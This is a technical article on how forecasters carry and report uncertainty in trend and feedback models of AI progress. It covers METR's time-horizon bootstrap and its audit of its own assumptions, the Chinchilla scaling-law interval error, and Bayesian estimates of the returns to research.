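# How Uncertainty Is Carried Through Growth Models of AI Progress, and How to Report It

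## Growth models of AI progress and where their uncertainty comes from

A growth model of AI progress is an equation, or a small set of equations, that describes how some measure of AI capability changes over time. Forecasters estimate the numbers in the equation from past data, or choose them by judgement, then run the model forward to get a date or a duration. Nobody knows those numbers exactly, and a modest error in one can move the answer by years. Forecasters therefore tend to run the model many times with different numbers and publish a range of answers. The range's usefulness depends on which kinds of uncertainty the forecasters included.

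Two kinds of model recur in this work. A trend model fits a line to past measurements and extends it. A feedback model describes a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so the speed of progress depends on how much progress has already happened.

### Trend models and the time horizon

A trend model needs a quantity to plot. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and ran each AI about eight times on every one. To each AI's record of successes and failures they fitted a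 curve:

$$p = \sigma\big(s\,(\log h - \log \tau)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $\tau$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when its input is zero. Fitting the curve gives the steepness $s$ and the horizon $h$. When $\tau$ equals $h$, the input is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon.

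One of the paper's main authors, writing later for METR, described the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that the AI can replace with a 50% success rate, and added that AIs usually finish such tasks much faster than people do. A horizon of five hours therefore does not mean that the AI can work unattended for five hours. The horizon also depends on the kind of work. The same method gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because AIs see poorly.

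When Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each AI's horizon against its release date, the points fell near a straight line. That line is the trend model:

$$\log_2 h(t) = a + b\,t$$

The time horizon at date $t$ is $h(t)$. The intercept $a$ is the line's height at $t = 0$, and the slope $b$ is the number of doublings per unit of time, so the doubling time is $1/b$. For AIs released between 2019 and early 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

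Anyone who wants the date at which the horizon reaches some threshold $H$ can rearrange the equation:

$$t^* = \frac{\log_2 H - a}{b}$$

The threshold in the paper is one working month, or 167 hours. OpenAI's o3, the best performer in the data, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. A working month is 91 times longer, which is 6.5 doublings. At 207 days each, those doublings take 3.7 years from o3's release. At 166 days they take 3.0 years, and at 240 days they take 4.3. The fitted line gives a somewhat later date because o3 is above it. The time to the threshold is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time, so the farther away the threshold is, the more an error in the doubling time shifts the date.

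### The feedback law

The second family comes from economics. Charles Jones published a model of economic growth in 1995 in which research produces ideas and ideas get harder to find, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces the current work on AI software back to it. In the notation of Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, with a constant $c$ to set the units, the law is:

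$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

$A$ is software quality, meaning the quality of the algorithms, data and code behind AI systems. Researchers often measure it by efficiency, so $A$ doubles when the same result needs half the computing power. Chan and colleagues acknowledge it is unclear how to weigh efficiency gains against new abilities. $E$ is research effort, measured in effective workers. The left-hand side is the rate at which software quality rises.

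Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the proportional growth rate, $c\,A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$, which makes the exponents easier to interpret. Doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda}$, so $\lambda$ measures how much extra researchers help. Doubling the quality divides the growth rate by $2^{\beta}$, so $\beta$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Other models use different letters for these exponents. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economy under AI automation, writes $\phi_S$ for $\beta$ and measures effort in dollars.

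The ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$, called the returns to research, is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If effort grows at a steady rate $g_E$, quality can grow at a steady rate $g_A$ only if the effect of added effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty. This requires $\lambda g_E = \beta g_A$, so $g_A/g_E = r$. Under steady exponential growth, cumulative effort doubles as often as effort does, so an $r$ of 1.4 means that quality doubles 1.4 times for each doubling of cumulative effort.

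So far nothing feeds back. The loop closes when AI systems do all the research, because better software then means more or better researchers. Chan and colleagues write this as $E = kA$, with $k$ a constant. Substituting it gives:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,k^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If $r$ is above 1, $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$ and the growth rate rises with $A$. If $r$ equals 1, growth is exponential, and if $r$ is below 1, growth slows. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) makes the corresponding point about whole economies, that standard research-based growth models give faster-than-exponential growth once AI can replace human labour, because output can then buy more labour.

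Chan and colleagues take $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, each the average of the central estimates from three subfields of AI research. With these values, each doubling of $A$ multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.39}$, about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they find that progress runs ten times faster after about 17 months.

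In this model, the ratio $r$ determines whether growth accelerates, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference $\lambda - \beta$. Halving both exponents leaves $r$ at 1.39 but reduces the difference to 0.195, and the tenfold speed-up then takes about 32 months. Readers of a forecast of takeoff length therefore need $\lambda - \beta$ as well as $r$.

The equation also reaches infinity at a finite date, or "blows up", whenever $r$ is above 1. Chan and colleagues treat this as the point where the model breaks down. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out that the date depends on what "a doubling time of 4.5 months" means. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the equation blows up after 19.0 months. If 4.5 months instead expresses the growth rate at the starting instant, the first doubling takes 3.9 months and the equation blows up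 after 16.7 months. The two readings agree in a trend model with a constant slope.

### What people ask of the models

Trend models are mostly used to estimate when a threshold will be crossed, as in the one-month example. Feedback models are used to estimate how long a takeoff will last, which requires defining its start and end. Chan and colleagues measure from full automation to a tenfold growth rate, but another modeller could reasonably choose other endpoints.

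People also want to know how likely acceleration is. In the feedback law with full automation, this is the probability that $r$ exceeds 1, and the published estimates of $r$ are too wide to settle whether it does. "Acceleration" can also refer to a different quantity, the amount by which a measured trend has already steepened. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns this quantity. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's AIs had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the true speed-up in capabilities could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Reasons for caution include that the index covers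 easily checked tasks and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

While people are still handing over research tasks to AI, the handover alone raises effort $E$, so progress can speed up for a while even if $r$ is below 1. A doubled pace of progress therefore does not show that $r$ is above 1.

### From data to a band

A range of forecast dates is produced in steps, from data to parameter estimates, draws, model runs, an outcome distribution, and finally the published band. The one-month forecast by Kwa and colleagues includes every step. Their data are task attempts and human completion times, and their parameter estimates are the intercept and slope of a fitted line. They randomly perturbed the data 10,000 times and refitted the line each time. Each refit gives one draw, which is a set of parameter values that occur together. For each draw, they ran the model by extending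 the line to 167 hours and reading off the date. The 10,000 dates form the outcome distribution, and the published band is the middle 80% of it, from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Some other forecasters sample their draws from a Bayesian posterior, the distribution you get by combining a prior belief with data. Others sample from a judged distribution, which a person sets without fitting anything. The later steps are the same wherever the draws come from, and the finished band looks the same too.

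An input that stays fixed from run to run adds nothing to the width of the uncertainty band. The usual METR analysis treats the human completion time of each task as exactly known, although some tasks have few human attempts and others only an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varies those times and carries the variation through to the results. The confidence intervals on individual horizons widened by 14%, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the human times shared an error as large as the differences between people, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Treating the times as exact therefore matters a good deal when quoting one AI's horizon but rather little when extending the trend, provided the errors do not grow with task length. ErnestScribbler could not rule out such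 growth, because stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks.

### Four sources of uncertainty

Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the true values of the numbers in a model whose form is taken as given. For example, someone who is sure that the trend line is straight still has to choose a doubling time. The 2019–2025 fit gives 207 days, while Chan and colleagues cite roughly three months for the period since 2024. The 6.5 doublings from o3 to a one-month horizon take 3.7 years at the first rate and 1.6 years at the second. More data would normally shrink this uncertainty, but the newest data are also the noisiest. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting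 harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that the apparent acceleration of those months might be real or might be a statistical artifact. Measurement was still a problem in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) included "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

Model-form uncertainty means not knowing which equations are right. The past horizons fit a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but they may also be the early part of a curve that bends upwards. The METR author quoted earlier thinks there is a good argument for the bend, since an AI that can do everything a person can would have an infinite horizon. He also warns that the timelines model of AI Futures, a forecasting group, is highly sensitive to how sharp the bend is. Changing the one parameter that controls the bend moves the model's arrival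 date for an "Automated Coder" between 2028 and 2050. A modeller can thus turn some of the uncertainty about form into uncertainty about a parameter, by writing an equation that can produce either the straight line or the bend. The result still leaves out any curves that the equation cannot produce.

A growth model with the wrong functional form can still give a very precise answer. Li and colleagues recall that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data and predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

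Process noise is the randomness in how events unfold, and it would remain even if every parameter were known. The feedback law has no process noise, because the same inputs always give the same curve. Li and colleagues add it by replacing smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random moments, more often as $A$ rises. If each improvement doubles $A$, the exponents are those of Chan and colleagues, and the first doubling is expected to take 4.5 months, then the equation blows up after 19 months on average. The middle 90% of simulated histories ranges from about 10 to 32 months, even though the parameters are fixed. A run of slow early discoveries is enough to produce the late dates. If each improvement adds only 5% to $A$, the chance delays largely cancel out, and the standard deviation of the blow-up time falls from 37% of the mean to about 10%. These figures show that a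 deterministic feedback model can leave out a lot of spread, but Li and colleagues offer them as illustrations, not forecasts of AI development, and nobody has measured how large a typical improvement is.

A scenario assumption is a condition that the modeller fixes without giving it a probability. The 17-month takeoff assumes full automation and ignores limits on compute and data. These conditions may not hold. According to the same paper, the limited data available suggest that a software-driven explosion is not possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow, and nobody knows whether they do. Trend forecasts also make such assumptions, though less visibly. Compute grew quickly throughout the years used for the 207-day estimate, so anyone who extends that trend assumes that compute will keep growing or that something else will make up for it. A modeller could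 instead give future compute a probability distribution, which would then contribute to the width of the band.

### Kinds of interval

A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over repeated samples, would produce ranges containing the true, fixed quantity a stated share of the time. The range of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time is meant as a confidence interval.

A credible interval contains a stated share of the posterior probability, given the prior and the model. Chan and colleagues report a 90% credible interval of 0.73 to 2.09 for $r$ in a subfield of AI research.

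A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future observation, so it must include process noise as well as parameter uncertainty. People can also set one by judgement. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, guessed the longest horizon that any AI would have by the end of the year. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40 hours. By March, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, she already thought her forecasts were much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

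A conditional band is a range of quantiles of the outcome distribution that is valid only if the model, its inputs and its scenario assumptions hold. The range of mid-2028 to mid-2030 that Kwa and colleagues give for the arrival of one-month AI is a conditional band, although they call it an 80% confidence interval. They state in the chart's caption that the plot leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, and that these two account for most of their uncertainty.

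## Bootstrap estimates of AI trends and what they leave out

METR's interval for the doubling time comes from a bootstrap, a method that uses the existing data to estimate how much a result would change with fresh data. A researcher with 240 measurements picks 240 of them at random, returning each one to the pool before picking the next, so some appear two or three times and others not at all. She fits her curve to this resample and records the parameters. After a few thousand rounds, the spread of the recorded values approximates the spread she would see if she repeated the whole study many times. The middle 95% of the values for a parameter serves as its 95% confidence interval.

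The bootstrap approximation works if the measurements are independent of one another and resemble the population the analyst wants to learn about, and if she fits the model properly in every round of resampling. Estimates of AI trends have had problems with all three conditions.

### METR's three-level bootstrap

Lack of independence is the easiest problem to fix. METR's current suite has about 230 tasks, and each AI usually attempts each task eight times. Those 1,800 or so attempts carry much less information than 1,800 unrelated ones would, because an AI that fails a task once will probably fail it again, and an AI that can build a small crossword can often build a larger one. Resampling single attempts would therefore give an interval that is too narrow. The usual fix is a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related results (Indeed, *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM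 evaluation*, 2026). METR's attempts are grouped by task, and its tasks are grouped into about 80 families of similar tasks, so METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples families, tasks and attempts.

The curve that METR refits each time is the one already given, $p = \sigma(s(\log h - \log \tau))$. METR chooses the steepness $s$ and the horizon $h$ separately for each AI, by maximising a weighted log-likelihood:

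$$\sum_{t} w_t\,\big[\,y_t \log p_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-p_t)\,\big], \qquad w_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_t}}$$

Here $y_t$ is the share of attempts at task $t$ that the AI passed, $p_t$ is the success rate that the curve predicts for the task, and $n_t$ is the number of tasks in its family. The weights are a compromise between counting every task equally and counting every family equally. A family of 16 tasks has a total weight of 4, compared with 16 under the first scheme and 1 under the second.

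One round of the bootstrap for one AI goes as follows:

1. Pick task families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original suite.
2. Within each chosen family, pick tasks with replacement.
3. For each chosen task, pick from the AI's attempts with replacement.
4. Recompute the weights, refit the curve and record the horizon.

With 80 families, a bootstrap round leaves out about 29 of them (37%) on average. This has little effect where the suite has many tasks, but a large effect at the top of the range, where a round can lose most of the tasks that an AI found hard.

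Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original suite, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper limit is 4.2 times the estimate, and the estimate is 2.7 times the lower limit. The upper side is wider because resamples that happen to omit the failures leave very little data to bring the fitted curve down. One of the paper's authors, writing for METR about the horizon's limitations, said he had no idea whether the "true" value was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. He put the usual error at a factor of about two in each direction, and larger for AIs near the top of the suite.

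### From horizons to a doubling time

The bootstrap can also give an interval for the doubling time. Each round produces a horizon for every AI, and a line fitted to the logarithms of those horizons against release dates gives one doubling time. If a round produces high horizons for the recent AIs and low ones for the early AIs, its doubling time is short. Kwa and colleagues used 10,000 rounds to get an interval of 166 to 240 days, which is about 19% either side of the estimate and far tighter than a factor of two.

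It is tighter partly because the AIs all face the same tasks. Tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard AIs find them, so a suite that happens to contain easy ones makes every AI look better. Write the estimated horizon of AI number $i$, released at date $t_i$, as

$$\log_2 \hat h_i = a + b\,t_i + u + e_i$$

where $u$ is an error that all the AIs share and $e_i$ is an error peculiar to one of them. The least-squares slope is then

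$$\hat b = b + \frac{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)\,e_i}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}$$

with $\bar t$ the average release date. The shared error has dropped out, because the distances of the dates from their average sum to zero. It raises or lowers the whole line without tilting it, and this is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon.

The bootstrap reproduces the cancellation only if all the AIs face the same resampled tasks in a given round. The reasoning of Kwa and colleagues suggests that they do. But METR wrote in its March 2026 description that the bootstrap runs "independently for each LLM". The description is about the interval on one AI's horizon, where independent resampling is harmless. If METR also resampled independently for the trend line, the bootstrap would treat the shared error as separate for each AI, and the interval for the slope would be too wide.

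Independent resampling makes the slope's interval too wide by an amount that depends on how much of the error the AIs share. Kwa and colleagues measured how far each AI beat or missed the success rate that a task's length predicts, and found an average correlation of 0.38 between AIs. The correlation between errors in horizons is a different quantity, but if it were also 0.38, the interval would be about 27% too wide, which at least errs on the side of caution.

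Errors that affect only part of the range of task lengths are worse, because they change the slope of the trend line. The early AIs' horizons come from tasks of a few seconds and the recent ones' from tasks of several hours, so a mistake about long tasks changes only the recent AIs' horizons. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings. If METR's estimates of their lengths are systematically off, it could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

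Something like this may have happened with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source software. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to it and got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with the 143 days they found for AIs from 2024 on their own set of tasks. The benchmark's time labels are annotators' guesses of how long each task takes. When METR timed people on four tasks labelled as taking under 15 minutes, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. If the labels on easy tasks are too short, the weaker AIs' horizons will be too short as well, which makes the trend line too steep. Resampling the benchmark's tasks would not have corrected this, because every resample would use the same labels.

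In any forecast far ahead, an error in the trend's slope matters more than an error in its level. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated from OpenAI's o1 to a one-month time horizon. If o1's true horizon were half as long as measured, AI would reach the one-month horizon 0.6 years later than projected. If the doubling time were twice as long, the delay would be 4.8 years.

The three-level bootstrap also does not resample the AIs themselves. The 207-day estimate rests on 12 frontier AIs, and its interval leaves out uncertainty about which AIs were released and when. If a company had released a strong system four months later, or not at all, the fitted line would have a different slope. Kwa and colleagues did resample the AIs in a separate test of their one-month forecast. They had little confidence in a trend fitted only to 2024 and 2025, because it rested on seven AIs.

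### The choice of suite and starting year

METR replaced its task suite in January 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives a table comparing doubling times on the two suites. For the whole period since 2019, the estimate barely changed, from 195.8 days (162 to 223) on the old suite to 196.5 on the new one. For AIs released since 2023, it fell from 165 days (129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161). The old estimate is above the new interval, and 131 days is only just inside the old one. The estimate since 2024 was 89 days.

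The interval for the whole period and the new interval since 2023 do not overlap because the starting year makes such a large difference. Both may be correct, since they describe average growth over different periods. But the bootstrap treats the starting year as fixed, so none of the intervals includes the uncertainty about which period is the best guide to future growth. For a forecaster, the choice of period matters more than the width of any interval.

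A longer period gives a more certain slope, since it increases the denominator in the formula above. This is why METR wrote its suite of very short tasks. An early fit to AIs from 2024 alone had given a doubling time of about three months, which METR thought too fragile to extrapolate, so it built tasks easy enough to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3. The drawback is that systems from 2019 now influence an estimate of how fast AI is improving today. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the new suite as confirmation of the faster trend, which had been based on about six data points. More and longer tasks make the recent horizons more reliable, but they do not add more AIs, and a slope fitted to two years of releases remains sensitive to each of them.

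A month later, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 had moved to 122.6 days (99.6 to 149.1), according to akimakimov in *AGI Progress Journal*. This was the figure on 20 February 2026, after Claude Opus 4.6 was added. The journal's own fits gave 100 days for record-setting AIs since 2024 and 45.5 days for the last six months. The six-month figure mostly shows how quickly estimates become unstable as the window shrinks. All these numbers predate a correction METR made in March.

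### METR's audit of its own assumptions

By March 2026 Opus 4.6 was close to the top of the suite, and METR found that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. It had just corrected one mistake. Until 3 March, its software had not maximised the likelihood alone. It had maximised

$$C \times \text{log-likelihood} - s^2$$

with $C$ set to 10. The second term is a regularisation penalty, which discourages extreme parameter values, and here it made every curve a little too shallow. A strong AI passes most of the suite, so a shallow curve that still matches its successes crosses the 50% line farther to the right, at a longer horizon. For a weak AI the effect runs the other way. METR raised $C$ to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible, and the horizons of recent AIs fell by up to 20%.

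The bootstrap had not revealed the error from the penalty, because every round applied the same penalty and all 10,000 horizons shifted together. The penalty raised the horizons of strong AIs and lowered those of weak ones, so it probably made the trend look slightly too fast, including in the January estimates.

#### The shape of the success curve

Every bootstrap round assumes a logistic curve. This curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, yet AIs occasionally fail tasks that ought to be trivial. If the curve predicts 99.9% success and the AI manages 90%, the likelihood drops so sharply that the fit flattens the whole curve. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the curve at the long end.

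METR demonstrated the effect by editing the data for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The edit could only improve the model's measured performance, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. The 80% horizon, which depends on the 50% horizon $h$ and the slope $s$ through $h \times 4^{-1/s}$, almost doubled to over two hours.

METR then tried about a dozen alternatives, including curves with thicker tails, a 99.5% ceiling on the success rate, and methods such as a rolling average that assume no particular curve. For recent AIs, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR left out one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked its predictions for the missing family. A logistic curve with the same steepness for all AIs predicted best. Calculated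 from the figures in METR's audit, Opus 4.6's horizon under this curve is about 8.4 hours, 30% below the published 12 hours from the standard method. Resampling with the standard curve would not have revealed this difference.

#### Public and private tasks

About 15% of the tasks are publicly available, and a developer could train on them by accident or on purpose. METR therefore refitted the horizons using only the private tasks. Most AIs' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, some up and some down, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

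Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. Its success rate on two of them was 100%, up from 0% and 25% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks showed no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on other machine-learning engineering work. METR concluded that the scores were probably legitimate and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can change a horizon.

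If METR is right, the bootstrap covers this uncertainty, since many of its rounds leave out some of the same tasks. But if an AI had seen the answers to some tasks, its horizon would be too high in every round that included them, and the interval would be centred on the wrong value.

#### Errors in the task lengths

METR is least sure about the human completion times. It compared repeated human attempts at the same task and found that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's "true" length. For tasks whose length a researcher had estimated, the factor was four. The bootstrap leaves this noise out because it holds each task's recorded length fixed.

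In ErnestScribbler's check, noise in the task lengths widened the intervals only moderately. But this noise can also shift the estimate, and adding more noise does not undo the shift. The longest recorded task times are likely to be too long by chance, which inflates the horizons of the strongest AIs. In a simple test, METR treated every task over eight hours as lasting exactly eight, and recent horizons fell by 10 to 15%.

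METR also used a technique called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". One first adds artificial noise of known size to the data and observes how the answer changes, then follows that relationship backwards to guess the answer with no noise at all. METR made 200 noisy copies of the data at each of several levels $\lambda$, where $\lambda = 1$ means adding as much variance as the original lengths already contain, and fitted

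$$\frac{h(\lambda)}{h(0)} = e^{k\lambda}$$

Setting $\lambda = -1$ removes the original noise, so the corrected horizon is $h(0)\,e^{-k}$. For Opus 4.6 this gave 7 hours 38 minutes, a reduction of 36%. The implied $k$ is about 0.45, meaning that adding the same amount of noise again raises the horizon by 56% on average. But in individual simulations, the effect ranged from no change to an increase of 150%. METR could not rule out any correction between zero and 60% for leading AIs.

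The noise did not substantially change the 50% horizons of AIs before Opus 4.5. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* offers a possible reason. Errors in estimated lengths had surprisingly little effect on METR's 2025 results, and the contributor suspected that METR had estimated the lengths well, or that most of the affected tasks were so hard that no AI ever solved them. An AI's failure on a task provides much the same information whether the task takes 10 hours or 20. The errors would matter more once AIs began to solve those tasks, which fits the timing of METR's result. Cotra likewise did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, because METR's suite has few very long tasks and their lengths are more often guesses.

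There may also be an error in the opposite direction. METR computes a task's length from successful human attempts only, and on the longer tasks people often failed more than half the time. Those who succeeded were probably quicker than average, or lucky. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspected that the recorded lengths of long tasks were too short, which would lead them to underestimate the pace of progress. The March audit left the failed attempts for later work. SIMEX corrects for random noise but not for this selection, so its lower horizons may still contain the resulting error.

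### How much the interval covers

METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction, and the bootstrap includes it. METR also concludes that under reasonable alternative analyses, the horizons mostly stay within the published intervals.

Both points need qualification. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, is wide enough to contain almost any alternative estimate. The direction of the alternatives is more informative, because most of them give shorter 50% horizons for recent AIs. Their effects can also add up. With private tasks only and the SIMEX correction, the standard curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, close to the lower limit of the interval. This is a central estimate, which would have its own wide interval.

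The bootstrap also captures only part of the uncertainty from task selection. It shows how the results would vary if METR drew another suite from the same population. But the current suite has no 40-hour tasks and none that require working with other people, so no resample can contain them. A METR author admits that this population is not well defined. METR mostly builds tasks that AIs cannot yet do but might manage within a year or two, and it needs tasks that a computer can grade.

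A time horizon also depends on whose hours it is measured in. On five issues from METR's own code repository, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so a horizon in contractor hours is very different from one in maintainer hours. If the ratio were the same for tasks of every length, switching between the two units would shift the forecast dates without changing the doubling time. At 207 days per doubling, a tenfold ratio would shift the dates by 1.9 years.

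### A bootstrap that barely refitted

A bootstrap interval can also fail in a cruder way, when the fitting in each round does not work. The best-known case in AI concerns the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. They had trained over 400 language models to find out how a developer should divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training data. One of their methods was to fit an equation for the model's prediction error, or loss:

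$$L = L_0 + \frac{P}{N^{x}} + \frac{Q}{D^{y}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters in the language model, $D$ is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, and the other letters on the right are constants to estimate. The equation implies that the best model size grows as the computing budget raised to the power $m = y/(x+y)$. If $m$ is one half, model size and data should grow at the same rate. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval for $m$ of 0.454 to 0.455.

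Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart and repeated the analysis with 4,000 bootstrap rounds. They estimated $m$ at 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018. The corresponding 80% interval is about 0.05 wide, 50 times the width of the original. Since an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, matching the original would take $50^2$ times as many runs, about 600,000.

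The narrow interval also excluded the better estimate. The original fit implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20, and their other methods and the new fit supported roughly that number.

One of the original paper's lead authors then explained that the team had averaged the fitting error over the training runs instead of summing it. This changed the scale of the error, so the optimiser, the program that searches for the best parameters, stopped too soon. It also stopped too soon in the bootstrap rounds, so the parameters hardly moved from their starting values, whatever the data. The interval therefore reflected the stopping rule more than the data.

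Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling* (April 2024) reported errors in how Besiroglu and colleagues had extracted the data from the chart for their replication. Their revised paper, released in May, kept the wide interval and added the original team's explanation. In *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, Sun and Xiao (2026) decoded 115 training runs from the exact coordinates stored in the original paper's file. They obtained an interval about 0.045 wide around an $m$ of 0.50, so imprecise reading of the chart cannot explain the difference from the original paper's narrow interval. They could also recreate the narrow interval by starting each round from the parameters of the finished fit, a common way to save computing time, instead of fitting each resample independently. The original paper's main finding, that model size and training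 data should grow together, held up throughout.

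## Bayesian estimates and expert-judged distributions

A bootstrap needs a collection of observations to resample. METR has thousands of task attempts, but someone estimating $r$, the returns to research, may have only one average growth rate for software quality in a whole field, and resampling a single number always gives the same number. Forecasters can instead sample from a Bayesian posterior or, if they have no useful data, from a judged distribution.

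### From prior to posterior

Write $\theta$ for all the parameters of a model and $D$ for the data. Bayes' rule is then

$$p(\theta \mid D) \;\propto\; p(D \mid \theta)\; p(\theta)$$

The prior, $p(\theta)$, is the probability the analyst gives to each set of parameter values before looking at the data. The likelihood, $p(D \mid \theta)$, is how probable the observed data would be if those values were true. The posterior is the product of the two, rescaled so that the total is 1.

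Most growth models are too complicated to give an exact formula for the posterior, so analysts sample from it, usually by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The program starts from one set of parameter values, proposes a small random move, and accepts or rejects the move depending on how it changes the product of the prior and the likelihood. After many steps, the share of time it has spent in each region roughly matches that region's posterior probability.

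Each stop is a complete set of parameter values, so a forecast can use it directly as a draw. If a high $\lambda$ fits the data only alongside a high $\beta$, the draws with a high $\lambda$ will also have a high $\beta$. A table that gives one interval for each parameter doesn't show this relationship.

### Estimating the returns to research

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares several ways to estimate $r$. The simplest is to divide the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort. This works when both grow exponentially, or when effort keeps rising and $\lambda$ is large, but it can mislead when $\lambda$ is small. It also gives no measure of uncertainty.

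The feedback law has three unknowns, $\lambda$, $\beta$ and the constant $c$. Estimating them requires at least three periods of measured growth, which means four dated values of $A$, or more if the noise is complicated. An analyst with far more data than this can use regression or maximum likelihood. When there is less data, Erdil and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods, because only prior information can make up for what is missing.

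A likelihood also requires an assumption about noise, since a law with no randomness would give zero probability to any data slightly off its curve. One of their versions is

$$\frac{dA}{A} = c\,A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}\,dt + \sigma\,A^{-\beta/2}E^{\lambda/2}\,dW$$

The first term is the feedback law from before. In the second, $dW$ is a small random shock and $\sigma$ sets its size. The shocks scale with the square root of the expected progress, so a larger research effort brings more randomness in total but less relative to the progress made.

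A model that allows only small shocks can give biased estimates when progress comes in jumps. The chess program Stockfish, for example, improved abruptly in 2020, when its developers added neural networks. Erdil and colleagues also compared two noise models that differ only in whether research done at the same moment is affected by the same random noise. The choice of noise model substantially changed the estimates of $\lambda$, $\beta$ and $r$.

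Their 90% intervals for $r$ are wide: 0.82 to 2.42 for computer vision, 0.46 to 3.67 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and 0.25 to 3.10 for linear programming, a standard optimisation method. All three include 1, the threshold for acceleration. The interval for SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to satisfy a logical formula, is 1.28 to 6.90. For computer chess, they estimated $r$ at 0.825.

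Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied the same Bayesian method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field, using the OpenAlex catalogue. For software quality, they had one average growth rate per field and assumed that progress had been constant. They could not use maximum likelihood because they had a single trend instead of a time series. They chose "relatively uninformative priors" under which exponential growth is the typical outcome.

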